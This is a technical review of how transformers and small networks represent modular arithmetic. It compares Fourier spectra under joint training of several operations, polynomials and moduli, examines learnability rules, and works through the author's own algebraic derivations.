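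The jointly trained network's spectra combined features of all three operations. Furuta and colleagues describe a sparse embedding, as for addition; a sparse neuron-logit map that favours cosines, as for subtraction; and cosine-biased components at all frequencies, as for multiplication.

The embedding cannot literally be both sparse and use all frequencies equally, but that description makes sense if addition produces peaks above an otherwise uniform spectrum, as the theory predicts. Furuta and colleagues used only the additive basis, so their plots show that multiplication contributes to the spectrum, but not how many multiplicative frequencies it uses.

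Furuta and colleagues call the joint representation "Pareto-optimal", meaning that any change that made it better for one operation would make it worse for another. This is an interpretation of the plots. They ran their ablations on networks trained on a single operation, so the results don't show which frequencies each operation depends on in the joint network.

### The conflict over addition and subtraction

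In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani report that networks trained on addition and subtraction together use the same Fourier spectrum for both operations. They attribute this to the two operations belonging to the same group. Their abstract doesn't give the modulus, the number of runs or a measure of overlap.

Furuta and colleagues found similar evidence in a network trained on all three operations. They measured how strongly the logits varied with each combination of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. In this network, the pattern was the same for addition and subtraction, although the two operations had produced quite different patterns when trained separately. The researchers infer that one representation can express both.

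In the informal replication, by contrast, addition and subtraction relied mainly on different frequencies. The experimenter trained a one-layer transformer with an operator token, using the original experiment's settings except for the smaller modulus. Test accuracy passed 99% after roughly 18,000 passes over the data, compared with 12,000 for addition alone. The experimenter then measured how much of each wave the logits contained, using cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) for addition and cos(2πk(a−b−c)/p) for subtraction. Addition relied mainly on frequency 28 and subtraction on frequency 8, although all the coefficients for subtraction were low.

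These findings could both be true. Both operations use the same number embeddings, so frequencies 8 and 28 both appear in a single embedding spectrum. Dalal and colleagues analyzed the embedding and output weights, while the replication measured the logits for each operation. If both operations used both frequencies but in different proportions, the weights could show a common spectrum while the logits showed different leading frequencies.

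The low coefficients for subtraction are harder to interpret. The network got nearly all subtractions right, so either the correct answer needed only a small lead over the other answers, or something other than the expected waves contributed to the output. Furuta and colleagues found such a component in their subtraction network. In the replication, test loss also fell only partway for some seeds, which suggests that training had not finished.

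One control experiment in the replication left out the operator token, so the network could not tell the two operations apart. Training accuracy stopped at about 86%, which is close to the best possible result (own derivation). The training set contained 30% of all examples, so for about 30% of the training examples, the same pair of numbers also appeared under the other operation. The network could get only half of these right, which limited its accuracy to about 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. The experimenter took the result as a failure to memorise, but the network had memorised nearly all the examples that did not conflict.

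Riemenschneider and Frank provide the largest set of networks trained on both addition and subtraction, but they did not compare the frequencies the two operations use. For each operation separately, they selected the five strongest frequencies in the hidden activations and removed everything else except the average. Across 20 networks, mean accuracy was then 99.2% for both operations, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points for each. We would expect identical figures if the two operations used the same frequencies, but the figures do not prove that they do.

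On balance, the evidence favours shared frequencies. Sharing is algebraically possible, Dalal and colleagues report it directly, and the logits in Furuta and colleagues' work are consistent with it. The evidence against it is the relative strength of a few waves, apparently in a single network. No experiment has yet tested whether addition and subtraction both need the same frequency by removing it from a jointly trained network and testing each operation separately.

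Joint training may also help subtraction. In Riemenschneider and Frank's experiments, 31 of 51 runs on subtraction alone failed, all because the network did not grok in at least one of the two vocabularies it had to learn. When training included addition, only 1 of 21 runs failed. However, the networks trained on both operations also saw twice as many examples. This could account for some of the improvement, and there was no control with a second copy of subtraction to test it.

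### Entangled spectra and how to separate them

According to Dalal and colleagues, networks trained on both addition and multiplication entangle the spectra of the two operations in the same embedding dimensions. This makes it harder to change one operation without affecting the other.

Operations can be entangled in this sense without sharing frequencies, and even when the network has not run out of room. For example, the first dimension of a two-dimensional embedding could contain an additive wave plus a multiplicative wave, and the second could contain the additive wave minus the multiplicative one. Both dimensions then contain both waves, but adding the two dimensions recovers the additive wave, and subtracting the second from the first recovers the multiplicative one (own derivation).

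Such mixing is expected in a transformer, because the next layer can undo any rotation of the embedding. The embedding has room for both sets of waves, so they can occupy directions at right angles even if every dimension contains a little of both. Editing individual dimensions would then damage both operations, but editing only the directions used by one operation might damage only that one.

Dalal and colleagues separate the spectra by adding an ℓ1 penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the absolute sizes of the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and output weights. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of squares instead. For a wave of size 1 stored in one dimension, both sums are 1. If the network spreads the wave evenly over two dimensions, at size 0.71 in each, the sum of squares is still 1 but the sum of absolute sizes rises to 1.41. An ℓ1 penalty therefore discourages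 this mixing, while weight decay does not.

Dalal and colleagues report that applying the penalty to groups of embedding dimensions separates the spectra of different tasks. They also report that ℓ1 regularisation makes training up to three times faster and bypasses grokking.

At p = 97, a multiplicative character written in the additive basis would have an ℓ1 norm six or seven times that of a single additive wave with the same energy (own derivation). An ℓ1 penalty in that basis should therefore help addition and discourage multiplication.

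*Grokking and the Fourier Manifold*, an independent researcher's project page, reports that penalizing all energy outside the five strongest additive frequencies made a transformer grok addition after 1,416 passes instead of about 55,000. Multiplication did not grok with or without the penalty.

The project also trained addition and multiplication together, with a penalty that rewarded concentration in both bases at once:

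| Network | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication | Concentration, additive basis | Concentration, multiplicative basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no penalty | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| One layer, strong penalty | 25.7% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Two layers, strong penalty | 35% | 32% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Two layers, weaker penalty | 33% | 63% | 0.71 | 0.73 |

No network had learned both operations after 200,000 passes. However, the one-layer network of Furuta and colleagues learned addition, subtraction and multiplication together once it had enough data. The project page therefore overgeneralizes in concluding that a single transformer layer cannot implement two Fourier algorithms and switch between them, even when its embedding supports both.

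The embedding may be part of the problem (own derivation). If it stored clean additive waves in some directions and clean multiplicative waves in others, the two concentrations could sum to at most about 1.17 at p = 59, the modulus of the project's main experiments. In the one-layer network they sum to 1.54. If both figures describe the whole embedding, the penalty must have produced waves that fit both bases fairly well but neither exactly. Giving each operation its own group of dimensions, as Dalal and colleagues do, would avoid this.

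### One operation in two vocabularies

In all of these experiments, the operations use the same symbols for the numbers. Riemenschneider and Frank used separate symbols to study why language models can transfer knowledge between languages that have no words in common. They trained one transformer on two "languages" for arithmetic modulo 113. Each language had its own input and output symbols for the 113 numbers, but both used the same attention layer and hidden neurons. Nothing in the data linked the symbol for 5 in one language to the symbol for 5 in the other.

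Addition alone cannot establish this link. Suppose that the second language renames every input x as ux + d, where u and d are fixed residues and u is not zero. The sums then come out as

(ua + d) + (ub + d) = u(a + b) + 2d

so if the output symbols follow the rule ux + 2d, every equation is still correct. There are 113 × 112 = 12,656 such renamings, and some of them move any given answer. For subtraction, the two shifts d cancel and the answers follow the rule ux. Zero then always stays zero, but the other numbers can still trade places. A third operation, the larger of a and b, depends on the ordinary order of the numbers and leaves only one possible naming.

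Riemenschneider and Frank trained networks under five conditions and analysed 20 successful networks from each. A network counted as successful if it reached 98% accuracy on unseen pairs for every operation in both languages. For each answer, they averaged the network's final internal activation over all inputs with that answer, then compared the two languages using two measures. The first is the cosine similarity between the activations for the same number, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. The second is the overlap between the eight-dimensional subspaces in which each language's answers vary, which is about 0.21 for unrelated subspaces.

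| Operations, in both languages | Answers that the task fixes | Failed runs | Similarity of matching answers | Overlap of subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | none | 0 of 20 | 0.015 | 0.944 |
| Addition and a second copy of it | none | 0 of 20 | 0.003 | 0.928 |
| Subtraction | zero | 31 of 51 | −0.008 | 0.889 |
| Addition and subtraction | zero | 1 of 21 | 0.039 | 0.855 |
| Addition and maximum | all | 52 of 72 | 0.843 | 0.924 |

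The two languages came to use the same small subspace under every condition, and accuracy depended on it. When Riemenschneider and Frank removed the addition subspace of one language, accuracy in the other fell by 98.9 percentage points. Removing a subspace taken from a separately trained network lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

The representations of matching numbers aligned only where the operations constrained them. With addition alone, their similarity was close to zero. Subtraction aligned the number 0, with a similarity of 0.907, but left the other numbers unrelated. Including the maximum operation in training aligned numbers in general. Most of the failed runs in that condition had learned everything but fell just short of the 98% threshold.

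Using the same weights for the input and output symbols within each language had the same effect as adding subtraction. Riemenschneider and Frank trained another 20 networks this way on addition alone. The input and output renamings then have to agree, so d must be 0 and zero stays fixed. When one language's answer was read with the other's output symbols, zero matched zero in 35 of 40 cases, compared with 1 of 40 before.

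Two languages can share a subspace without sharing frequencies. Riemenschneider and Frank say they did not establish whether the two languages use the same frequencies. Their data suggest that they usually do not (own derivation). Renaming x as ux turns a wave of frequency k into one of frequency ku, so the same circle inside the network can have frequency 14 in one language and 35 in the other.

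In the subtraction networks, zero sits at nearly the same point in both languages. If each circle also had the same frequency and direction in both, every other number would coincide too. But the average similarity for non-zero answers was −0.016, with a standard deviation of 0.026 across the 20 networks. The two languages therefore appear to share the circles and the mechanism that adds angles, but place the numbers around each circle in different orders.

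Riemenschneider and Frank did not train addition with multiplication, but the same algebra gives a prediction (own derivation). A renaming that respects both operations must satisfy

(ua + d)(ub + d) = u·ab + 2d

for all a and b. This is possible only if d = 0 and u = 1, so the pair fixes every number, just as addition and maximum do. Two languages that both add and multiply should therefore tend to align all their numbers, and with them their frequencies.

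### Number of frequencies and sparsity after joint training

None of these experiments compared the number of frequencies in a joint network with the number in matched single-task networks. The closest evidence comes from Riemenschneider and Frank, who kept five frequencies for each operation and language. Average accuracy on addition was then 100% in networks that learned only addition, 99.2% in those that also learned subtraction, and 94.1% in those that also learned the maximum. Most networks trained on both addition and subtraction can therefore add with five frequencies, as single-task networks can.

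Because Riemenschneider and Frank fixed the number of frequencies at five in advance, they could not detect a change from three to five. The lower figure for the maximum could mean that those networks spread addition over more frequencies, but it varied widely (standard deviation 9.7 percentage points). The answers in each language took up about eight to ten effective dimensions. Each frequency uses two dimensions, so that is enough for four or five frequencies (own derivation).

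Training on addition and subtraction together thus seems to preserve a sparse spectrum. When multiplication is included, whether the spectrum is sparse depends on the basis. In the additive basis, the joint embedding of Furuta and colleagues has both peaks and a broad background. FFD can't establish how sparse this embedding is, because its value depends on the threshold. Furuta and colleagues chose a threshold of one half after finding that, relative to the rise in test accuracy, FFD fell too late with lower thresholds and too early with higher ones.

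The multiplicative transform that Nguyen used would show whether a joint network stores multiplication in a few characters, but this simple measurement is missing. So far, the only joint networks with published figures in both bases are those on the project page, and none of them learned both operations.

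## Do polynomial tasks reuse the representations of addition and multiplication?

A modular polynomial such as ab + b combines multiplication and addition in a single task, with one operator token and one answer for each input pair. If networks reuse the representations of the simpler operations, the spectrum for ab + b should contain both additive and multiplicative waves. Furuta and colleagues (2024) concluded that this is roughly what happens. They call it "superposition", meaning that features of several operations coexist in one spectrum, not that the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

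Algebra offers a simpler explanation for most of the polynomials they trained. As with multiplication, a learned embedding can place the residues around a circle in any order, and the output weights can attach any answer to any angle. The mechanism for addition can therefore compute every function of the form

h(g₁(a) + g₂(b))

where g₁ and g₂ relabel the inputs and h relabels the result. In a² + b², squaring relabels the inputs. In (a + b)², it relabels the output. The polynomial ab + b equals (a + 1)b, which is a multiplication and hence an addition of discrete logarithms. A network that solves these tasks in this way reuses the mechanism for addition, but not necessarily its waves.

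### The spectra of single polynomials

Furuta and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each polynomial and examined the embedding and the neuron-logit map in the additive basis:

| Polynomial | Embedding | Neuron-logit map | Waves the embedding needs (own derivation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | All frequencies, mostly cosines | Sparse | Waves in a² |
| a² − b | Sparse peaks with a strong cosine bias | Sparse | Waves in a² and waves in b |
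| (a + b)ⁿ | Sparse, mostly balanced | Similar to multiplication | Ordinary additive waves |
| a² + ab + b² | No sparse pattern | Less biased than for (a + b)ⁿ | No small set known |

The embeddings for a² + b² and multiplication consist of different waves, although they look alike in the additive basis (own derivation). The wave e^(2πika²/p) has strength √p at every additive frequency, just as a multiplicative character does at every non-zero one. The wave for a² + b² contains only cosines because a and −a have the same square, so a² + b², unlike multiplication, can do without sines.

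Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, used the same kind of Gauss sum to show that a² + b² involves every pair of additive frequencies. By contrast, a² + b involves every frequency in a but only one in b. This explains the mixed spectrum of a² − b. Both inputs use the same embedding, so the broad cosine background from a² appears alongside the sharp peaks from b.

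For sums of higher powers, aⁿ + bⁿ, FCR fell more when n was even and FFD fell more when n was odd. The effect on FCR is expected, since a and −a have the same value when raised to an even power.

Powers of a sum reverse the pattern, with a sparse embedding and a dense neuron-logit map. The network can add a and b with a few ordinary waves and apply the power in the output weights, which would explain the reversal. It wouldn't explain why Furuta and colleagues found that the embedding's FCR dropped significantly when n was even. The network still needs sines in that case, because (a + b)² and (−a + b)² usually differ.

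They describe ab + a + b as similar to multiplication but with more sines, and note that it equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. The shift by one accounts for the extra sines, because it leaves a character equally strong at every non-zero frequency but turns part of each cosine into a sine and vice versa (own derivation).

On ab + b, both FFD and FCR fell during grokking, which Furuta and colleagues interpret as features of addition and multiplication appearing together. However, ab + b = (a + 1)b, so the task needs no additive waves, only one set of characters for b and a shifted copy of it for a. If the two sets occupy separate dimensions, the shift lowers FFD only if one parity of character, even or odd, has more than seven times the energy of the other (own derivation). FFD may therefore have fallen because the energy was that uneven, because the two sets shared dimensions, or because the network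 did use additive waves. A multiplicative transform of the weights could distinguish these possibilities.

### Reusing frozen parts of trained networks

If polynomial tasks reuse the representations of addition and multiplication, a network should learn polynomials faster when it starts with the parts that hold those representations. Furuta and colleagues tested this by extending their experiments with frozen embeddings and bodies to polynomials. They tried shares of the pairs from 30% to 90%, and the table gives the smallest share at which the network grokked.

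| Task | No frozen part | Addition embedding | Multiplication embedding | Addition body | Multiplication body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | never | 30% | 30% |
| 2a + 3b | 40% | 30% | never | 30% | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | never | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| a² − b | 40% | 40% | never | 30% | 30% |
| (a + b)² | 30% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | never | never | never |
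| a² + ab + b² | 80% | 90% | 70% | never | never |
| a³ + ab | 90% | never | never | never | never |

Frozen parts helped with the linear expressions and with ab + b. For higher degrees, they mostly made no difference or did harm, although either body helped with a² − b. Parts from subtraction networks were usually less useful than those from addition networks.

The embedding results broadly follow the algebra. An embedding trained on addition suits 2a + b and (a + b)², but one trained on multiplication suits neither. The multiplication embedding also helps only a little with ab + b, as the algebra suggests, since this equals (a + 1)b, which requires the characters of a + 1. Adding one scrambles discrete logarithms, so each shifted character spreads almost evenly over all the unshifted ones (own derivation). The multiplication body transfers better because the new embedding can supply the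 right waves.

Even where transfer succeeded, the network may not have reused the same frequencies. In the standard solution for 2a + b, a neuron that responds to b at frequency k responds to a at frequency 2k. An embedding with five random key frequencies out of 48 contains only 0.43 pairs of the form (k, 2k) on average (own derivation). The later layers must have either doubled the angles or used weak waves at frequencies outside the key set.

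### Training several polynomials together

Furuta and colleagues also trained four mixtures, each with 30% of the pairs per polynomial:

| Mixture | Hardest member trained alone | Effect of joint training |
|---|---|---|
| a + b and ab + b | ab + b: 6.1% test accuracy at 30%, groks at 50% | Promotes grokking |
| a² + b², (a + b)² and a² + ab + b² | a² + ab + b²: 34% at 30%, groks at 80% | Helps it generalise at 30% |
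| (a + b)³ and a³ + ab | a³ + ab: 4.9% at 30%, groks at 90% | Accuracy improves, then levels off |
| (a + b)³ and a³ + ab² + b | a³ + ab² + b: 4.0% at 30%, only 18% at 90% | Accuracy improves, then levels off |

The quadratic mixture is the clearest success. A polynomial that needs 80% of the pairs on its own generalises with 30% when the network also learns two related ones. Furuta and colleagues infer that all three need the same representation. Another explanation is that the two easier answers determine the harder one (own derivation):

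a² + ab + b² = ½ [(a² + b²) + (a + b)²]

where ½ means the residue that gives 1 when doubled. A network that has learned the two easier tasks has everything it needs for the third. No such formula gives a³ + ab or a³ + ab² + b from (a + b)³ alone, which may be why the cubic mixtures stall. Pairing a² + ab + b² with two easy polynomials that do not determine it, such as a + b and (a + b)³, would test this explanation.

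The success of joint training on ab + b seems to conflict with the earlier result that addition and multiplication interfere when trained together. In the transfer experiments, ab + b did not grok at any fraction with a frozen addition embedding, but it grokked at 30% with a frozen addition body. The benefit of joint training may therefore come from the layers that combine waves rather than from shared frequencies, which could explain both results.

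Furuta and colleagues report only test accuracy for these mixtures. Nobody appears to have published the spectrum of a network trained jointly on several polynomials, so it is unknown how many frequencies such a network uses or whether the tasks share them.

### A hand-built network for any polynomial

Training fails on many polynomials that a network can in principle compute. Doshi and colleagues showed this in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) by writing down explicit weights. Their network works in three steps:

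1. For each term, such as ab³, a small network adds the discrete logarithms, log a + 3 log b, and produces a score for every possible value of the term.
2. A steep softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, sets the highest-scoring value close to 1 and all others close to 0.
3. A further network multiplies the terms by their coefficients and adds them.

The last step extends modular addition from two numbers to many. To add S terms, each hidden neuron sums one wave per term, each with its own random phase, and raises the total to the power S. Expanding this power gives many products. In one of them, every term appears exactly once, and the neuron's output weight cancels that product's phases. The other products keep random phases and average out over many neurons. The number of these other products grows exponentially with S, and so does the width the network needs. Training produces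 similar weights. A network with 5,000 neurons trained to add four numbers mod 11 grokked, and its neurons became periodic.

The hand-built network scored 100% on all pairs (a, b) for three polynomials of three terms each, including 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³, at both p = 97 and p = 23. According to Doshi and colleagues, networks trained in the ordinary way do not learn any of these polynomials. The hand-built network has more stages than the two-layer networks they trained, so its success doesn't show that those networks could use the same method.

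They then proposed a rule for which polynomials training can learn. A two-layer network reaches 100% test accuracy if the polynomial has the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)). This is the relabelled addition described above. They conjecture that the rule also holds for transformers and deeper networks. Formally it only says which polynomials are learnable, but they also expect the others to fail, and they tested both groups by making small changes to polynomials of the right form. Training used half of the pairs:

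| Polynomial | Accuracy, p = 97 | Accuracy, p = 23 | Changed version | Accuracy, p = 97 | Accuracy, p = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | 100% | 100% | add ab | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ | 100% | 100% | subtract a² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | 100% | 100% | subtract b | 72.32% | 2.64% |

All the networks fitted their training data perfectly. A shortage of neurons can't explain the failures either, at least at p = 23, where the network had 5,000 neurons for only 529 pairs.

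### Does factorisation decide what networks learn?

Furuta and colleagues proposed a different rule. They observed that (a + b)² groks easily while a² + ab + b² does not, and attributed the difference to whether the polynomial can be factorised. By "factorizable" they mean something narrow, namely powers of a + b or a − b, possibly with lower powers of the same expression added. In the ordinary sense of the word, the claim fails for their own main example (own derivation). Modulo 97,

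(a − 35b)(a − 61b) = a² − 96ab + 2135b² ≡ a² + ab + b²

because −96 and 2135 both leave remainder 1. The polynomial has no such factors over the integers, but the network only ever sees remainders. It splits in this way for every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, including 97, and for no prime that leaves remainder 2, such as 59 or 113.

The polynomial a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) is also a product of two linear factors, and it groks at 30%, so factorisation does not separate the easy polynomial from the hard one. Factorisation is not necessary either, since Furuta and colleagues report broadly the same trends for a² + b² modulo 59, where it has no linear factors, as at p = 97.

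Doshi and colleagues' form does separate the two. For a² − b², squaring relabels both inputs. No relabelling works for a² + ab + b² (own derivation). Fix a and list the answers for every b. Completing the square gives

a² + ab + b² ≡ (b + 49a)² + 25a² (mod 97)

so each answer in the list occurs twice or not at all, except 25a², which occurs once. As a changes, the exceptional answer changes too. Under a relabelled addition, however, every value of a would give the same list of answers in a different order. Two values of b could share a label only if they always gave the same answer, which never happens here. In a relabelled multiplication, all the lists but one would have to match, so that is ruled out as well.

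The form also fits the other results of Furuta and colleagues well. Of the 35 different operations in their summary, 31 have it and four do not (own derivation):

| | Operations | Share of pairs needed to grok |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled addition or multiplication | 31 | At most 50% for 30 of them, 70% for (a − b)⁴ |
| a² + ab + b² | 1 | 80% |
| a³ + ab | 1 | 90% |
| a² + ab + b² + a | 1 | Not grokked at 90% (67% accuracy) |
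| a³ + ab² + b | 1 | Not grokked at 90% (18% accuracy) |

The form is a poor guide to how much data a task needs. Both a + b and 2a + b have it, but a + b groks with 30% of the pairs and 2a + b needs 50%. The two polynomials that grokked at 80% and 90% lack the form, so a task can sometimes be learned without it.

### Partial success through symmetry

The intermediate accuracies look like partial knowledge of the polynomial, but simpler regularities can produce them (own derivation). Swapping a and b does not change a² + ab + b². A network that memorises its training pairs and ignores the order of the inputs gets a test pair right whenever the swapped pair was in the training set. Its accuracy should therefore be close to the training share:

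| Share of pairs in training | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on a² + ab + b² | 34% | 47% | 56% | 65% | 74% |

Without positional embeddings, the transformer of Furuta and colleagues can learn this symmetry easily.

The 72.32% accuracy in Doshi and colleagues' experiment has a similar explanation. Modulo 97, the residues a, 35a and 61a all have the same cube, so they give the same answer in (5a³ + 2b⁴)² − b. If a network treats them alike and otherwise memorises, it fails on a test pair (a, b) only when (35a, b) and (61a, b) are both missing from the training set. With half of the pairs in training, its expected accuracy is about 74%. Modulo 23, different residues have different cubes, so the network can't use this shortcut, and accuracy was 2.64%.

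With a high training fraction, such shortcuts are almost enough to solve the task. Furuta and colleagues found that a³ + ab grokked with 90% of the pairs at p = 97 but not at 59 or 113, and did not explain why. At p = 97, replacing (a, b) with (35a, 61b) or (61a, 35b) leaves the answer unchanged, while 59 and 113 have no such replacement. A network that memorised its training pairs and used this symmetry would get about 99% of the test pairs right. With 80% of the pairs it would still get 96% right, but measured accuracy was only 16%. If the symmetry explains the result, the network must start using it at a training fraction between 80% and 90%. Training at more primes with and without this symmetry would test the explanation.

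Hwang and Park argue in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) that symmetry drives grokking in general. They measured how much a network's predictions differ between inputs that should give the same answer. In 20 runs per task, networks reached perfect test accuracy once this difference fell below a threshold. The polynomials they tested were (a + b)², (a + b)³ and a + ab + b, which are all relabelled additions or multiplications. They used counterparts of both commutativity and associativity for these polynomials. The network with 72.32% accuracy suggests that learning one symmetry of a task is not enough to reach perfect accuracy.

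### Newer tests of the boundary

Later work suggests that the number of products a task requires may matter more than whether the task fits a particular formula. Kam and colleagues studied a network that has to output the wave e^(2πi·f(a,b)/p) directly. Its neurons raise their input to a fixed power k between 2 and 6, so the network can only output a sum of at most k + 1 products, each a function of a times a function of b. The wave for a² + b² is a single such product, but the wave for ab needs 97, and even the network with k = 6 is limited to seven.

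With learned embeddings, this network solved 38 of 39 tasks, including a² + b, a + b² and a² + b². It failed only on ab, for every k and all three seeds. An ordinary two-layer network also learned ab, though its test accuracy rose thousands of steps after its training accuracy. This network has a separate output for each answer, so it can use multiplicative characters, for which ab is again a single product, χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). The additive wave for a² + ab + b² also needs 97 products, since it is the wave for ab multiplied by a factor for each input (own derivation). But no relabelling turns this polynomial into addition or multiplication, so it can't be reduced to a single product in the same way.

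Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning words in groups*, applied a similar idea to expressions such as aba in arbitrary finite groups. They represent a task as a three-dimensional table with a 1 wherever c is the answer for a and b. The table's tensor rank, the smallest number of products that add up to it, is often far below the maximum, and their networks found solutions of low rank. Groups in which order matters are more informative than modular addition, where every such expression reduces to c₁a + c₂b. On aba for the 24 permutations of four objects, a network with 64 hidden neurons reached a median test accuracy of 98% over 20 runs and a best of 100%. That task is not a relabelled version of the group's multiplication (own derivation), so low rank appears to cover learnable tasks that Doshi and colleagues' form would miss. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) also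 found that low rank or sparsity in the table defining a multiplication often speeds up generalisation.

The training data can also affect which functions a network learns. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024), a transformer learned three functions of 16 inputs that lie outside Doshi and colleagues' class, giving exactly the right answer in 95.1% to 96.2% of cases. One of them squares the sum of all the inputs and then adds the first input, modulo 257. The training data included many easier examples in which most inputs were zero. The inputs were supplied as points on a circle, and the loss was modified to keep predictions away from the circle's centre. Because the inputs were already encoded this way, the experiment does not show which frequencies the transformer would choose by itself.

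## What happens when one network learns several moduli?

Operations that share a modulus p can all use the same ⌊p/2⌋ waves, but changing the modulus changes which waves are available. A wave works for addition modulo m only if it repeats exactly every m steps, because a + b and a + b − m have to land on the same point of the circle. Whether two moduli can share waves therefore depends on their common factors. Several experiments have trained one network on many moduli, but they mostly measured accuracy rather than frequencies.

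### Nested and coprime moduli

We can compare waves across moduli by writing each one as a number of turns per step. Frequency k modulo m makes k/m of a turn per step, and two waves are the same if these fractions are equal. If q divides m, the moduli are nested, and every wave for q is also a wave for m. For example, with q = 7 and m = 28, j/7 = 4j/28, so the three waves for 7 are frequencies 4, 8 and 12 modulo 28.

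Nesting helps the smaller modulus more than the larger one. Frequencies 4, 8 and 12 repeat every seven steps, so each has the same value at 2, 9, 16 and 23, and a network that adds modulo 28 needs at least one other frequency. The other 11 of the 14 frequencies modulo 28 do not repeat every seven steps, so they are unsuitable for addition modulo 7.

Two moduli whose greatest common divisor is g share ⌊g/2⌋ non-constant frequencies (own derivation). For example, 12 and 18 share three, although neither divides the other. Coprime moduli, for which g = 1, have only the constant wave exactly in common.

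Coprime moduli can still have waves that almost match. The frequencies 12/97 and 11/89 differ by 1/8,633 of a turn per token, so their waves drift apart by only about 4 degrees over 97 tokens. This is the closest match between the moduli 97 and 89. The next closest pair, 24/97 and 22/89, drifts apart by about 8 degrees.

A wave that nearly fits two moduli can't help the network distinguish which one to apply (own derivation). For example, a sum of 100 gives 3 modulo 97 and 11 modulo 89, which are eight steps apart. A wave that advances 12/97 of a turn per step covers 96/97 of a turn in eight steps, so the two answers lie less than 4 degrees apart on its circle. Any wave that nearly completes a whole number of turns in both 97 and 89 steps has this problem, because it also nearly completes a whole number of turns in the eight steps between them. To separate the two tasks, the network needs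 other waves that fit only one of the moduli.

A network could also solve the task without modulus-specific waves (own derivation). With two inputs a and b, the answer is always either a + b or a + b − p. If the network represented the ordinary size of a + b, it could subtract the modulus given in the input when the sum is at least p. It would then store numbers along a line or an open arc instead of on closed circles.

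### Reusing parts through the Chinese remainder theorem

Moduli that are not nested can still have parts in common. The Chinese remainder theorem states that if n is a product of coprime factors, the remainders modulo those factors determine a residue modulo n, and every combination of remainders occurs exactly once. Addition works separately in each factor:

| | Modulo 28 | Modulo 4 | Modulo 7 |
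|---|---|---|---|
| a | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| a + b | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The natural parts are prime powers. The factor 4 can't be split into 2 and 2, because two remainders modulo 2 do not determine a remainder modulo 4.

Suppose that one network learns the moduli 20, 28 and 35, which are 4 × 5, 4 × 7 and 5 × 7. Seven waves are enough for all three tasks, with two for 4, two for 5 and three for 7. If every wave has equal weight, the right answer scores higher than any other answer by at least 40% of the highest possible score in each task (own derivation). The network would need a signal for the modulus, such as a token, to switch off the waves for 5 when the modulus is 28.

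Networks trained on a single composite modulus do not seem to favour such waves. According to McCracken and colleagues, the neurons instead learn an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 repeats every six steps, so it responds equally to all residues in a coset, meaning a set of residues with the same remainder modulo 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same frequency never repeats exactly, so the neuron responds to an approximate coset, a set of residues that lie close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues found that whether the modulus was prime or composite had little effect, so any preference for reusable parts would have to come from joint training.

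### An auxiliary modulus that makes addition easier

Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, trained transformers on two nested moduli. The task is to add N numbers modulo q. Networks find ordinary addition easy, so Kikuchi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to wraps, the number of times the total passes the modulus. To reduce them, they introduce a second modulus Kq, with K between 4 and 9 in their main experiments. The inputs still lie between 0 and q − 1, but the label y for each example follows a random rule:

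y = (x₁ + … + x_N) mod q, with probability 1 − r

y = (x₁ + … + x_N) mod Kq, with probability r

The input doesn't show which line produced the label, so the network trains on randomly mixed labels. The conflict between the labels disappears at test time, at least in the version with ordinary number tokens (own derivation). In that version, the network has Kq possible answers, but Kikuchi and colleagues use only the scores of the first q. Both labels leave the same remainder when divided by q, so an auxiliary label among the first q answers equals the main label, and the score of any other auxiliary label is ignored.

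Ignoring rounding, the expected number of wraps for the main task is

N(q − 1) / 2q

or about N/2. Mixing in the auxiliary modulus multiplies this average by 1 − r + r/K. Kikuchi and colleagues compare their method with the one in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, which replaces many training inputs with zeros. That sparse-input method multiplies the expected number of wraps by about 2/3 when N is large.

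The abstract probably misstates the conditions for one of its results. For N = 64, q = 974,269 and 100,000 training samples, it reports 97.0% relaxed accuracy with the auxiliary modulus and 9.5% with the sparse-input method. The paper's results table lists these two figures under N = 128 and one million samples. For N = 64 and one million samples, it lists 97.8% and 55.8%. The discussion of the results also describes N = 128 as the setting where the sparse-input method barely learns.

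Relaxed accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it is within 5% of the modulus on either side of the right answer. Random guessing would therefore score 10%, so the sparse-input method had learned nothing at N = 128. The auxiliary modulus also improved exact accuracy. At N = 16 and q = 257, it reached 93.0% with 100,000 samples, while the sparse-input method reached 63.8% with a million.

The advantage of the auxiliary modulus depends on the set-up, however. Kikuchi and colleagues compared it with the sparse-input method in 16 configurations at N = 8 and q = 97, and it did better in 14. But the sparse-input method with dropout produced the two best results overall, 97.2% and 98.5%, in configurations where the auxiliary modulus reached only 17.5% and 14.2%.

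Fewer wraps can't be the whole explanation either (own derivation). At N = 64 and q = 974,269, Kikuchi and colleagues used K = 4 and r = 0.2, which lowers the average from 32 wraps to about 27. Sparse inputs lower it further, to about 21, yet accuracy was worse. They argue that sparse training has a separate disadvantage, because test inputs rarely contain zeros.

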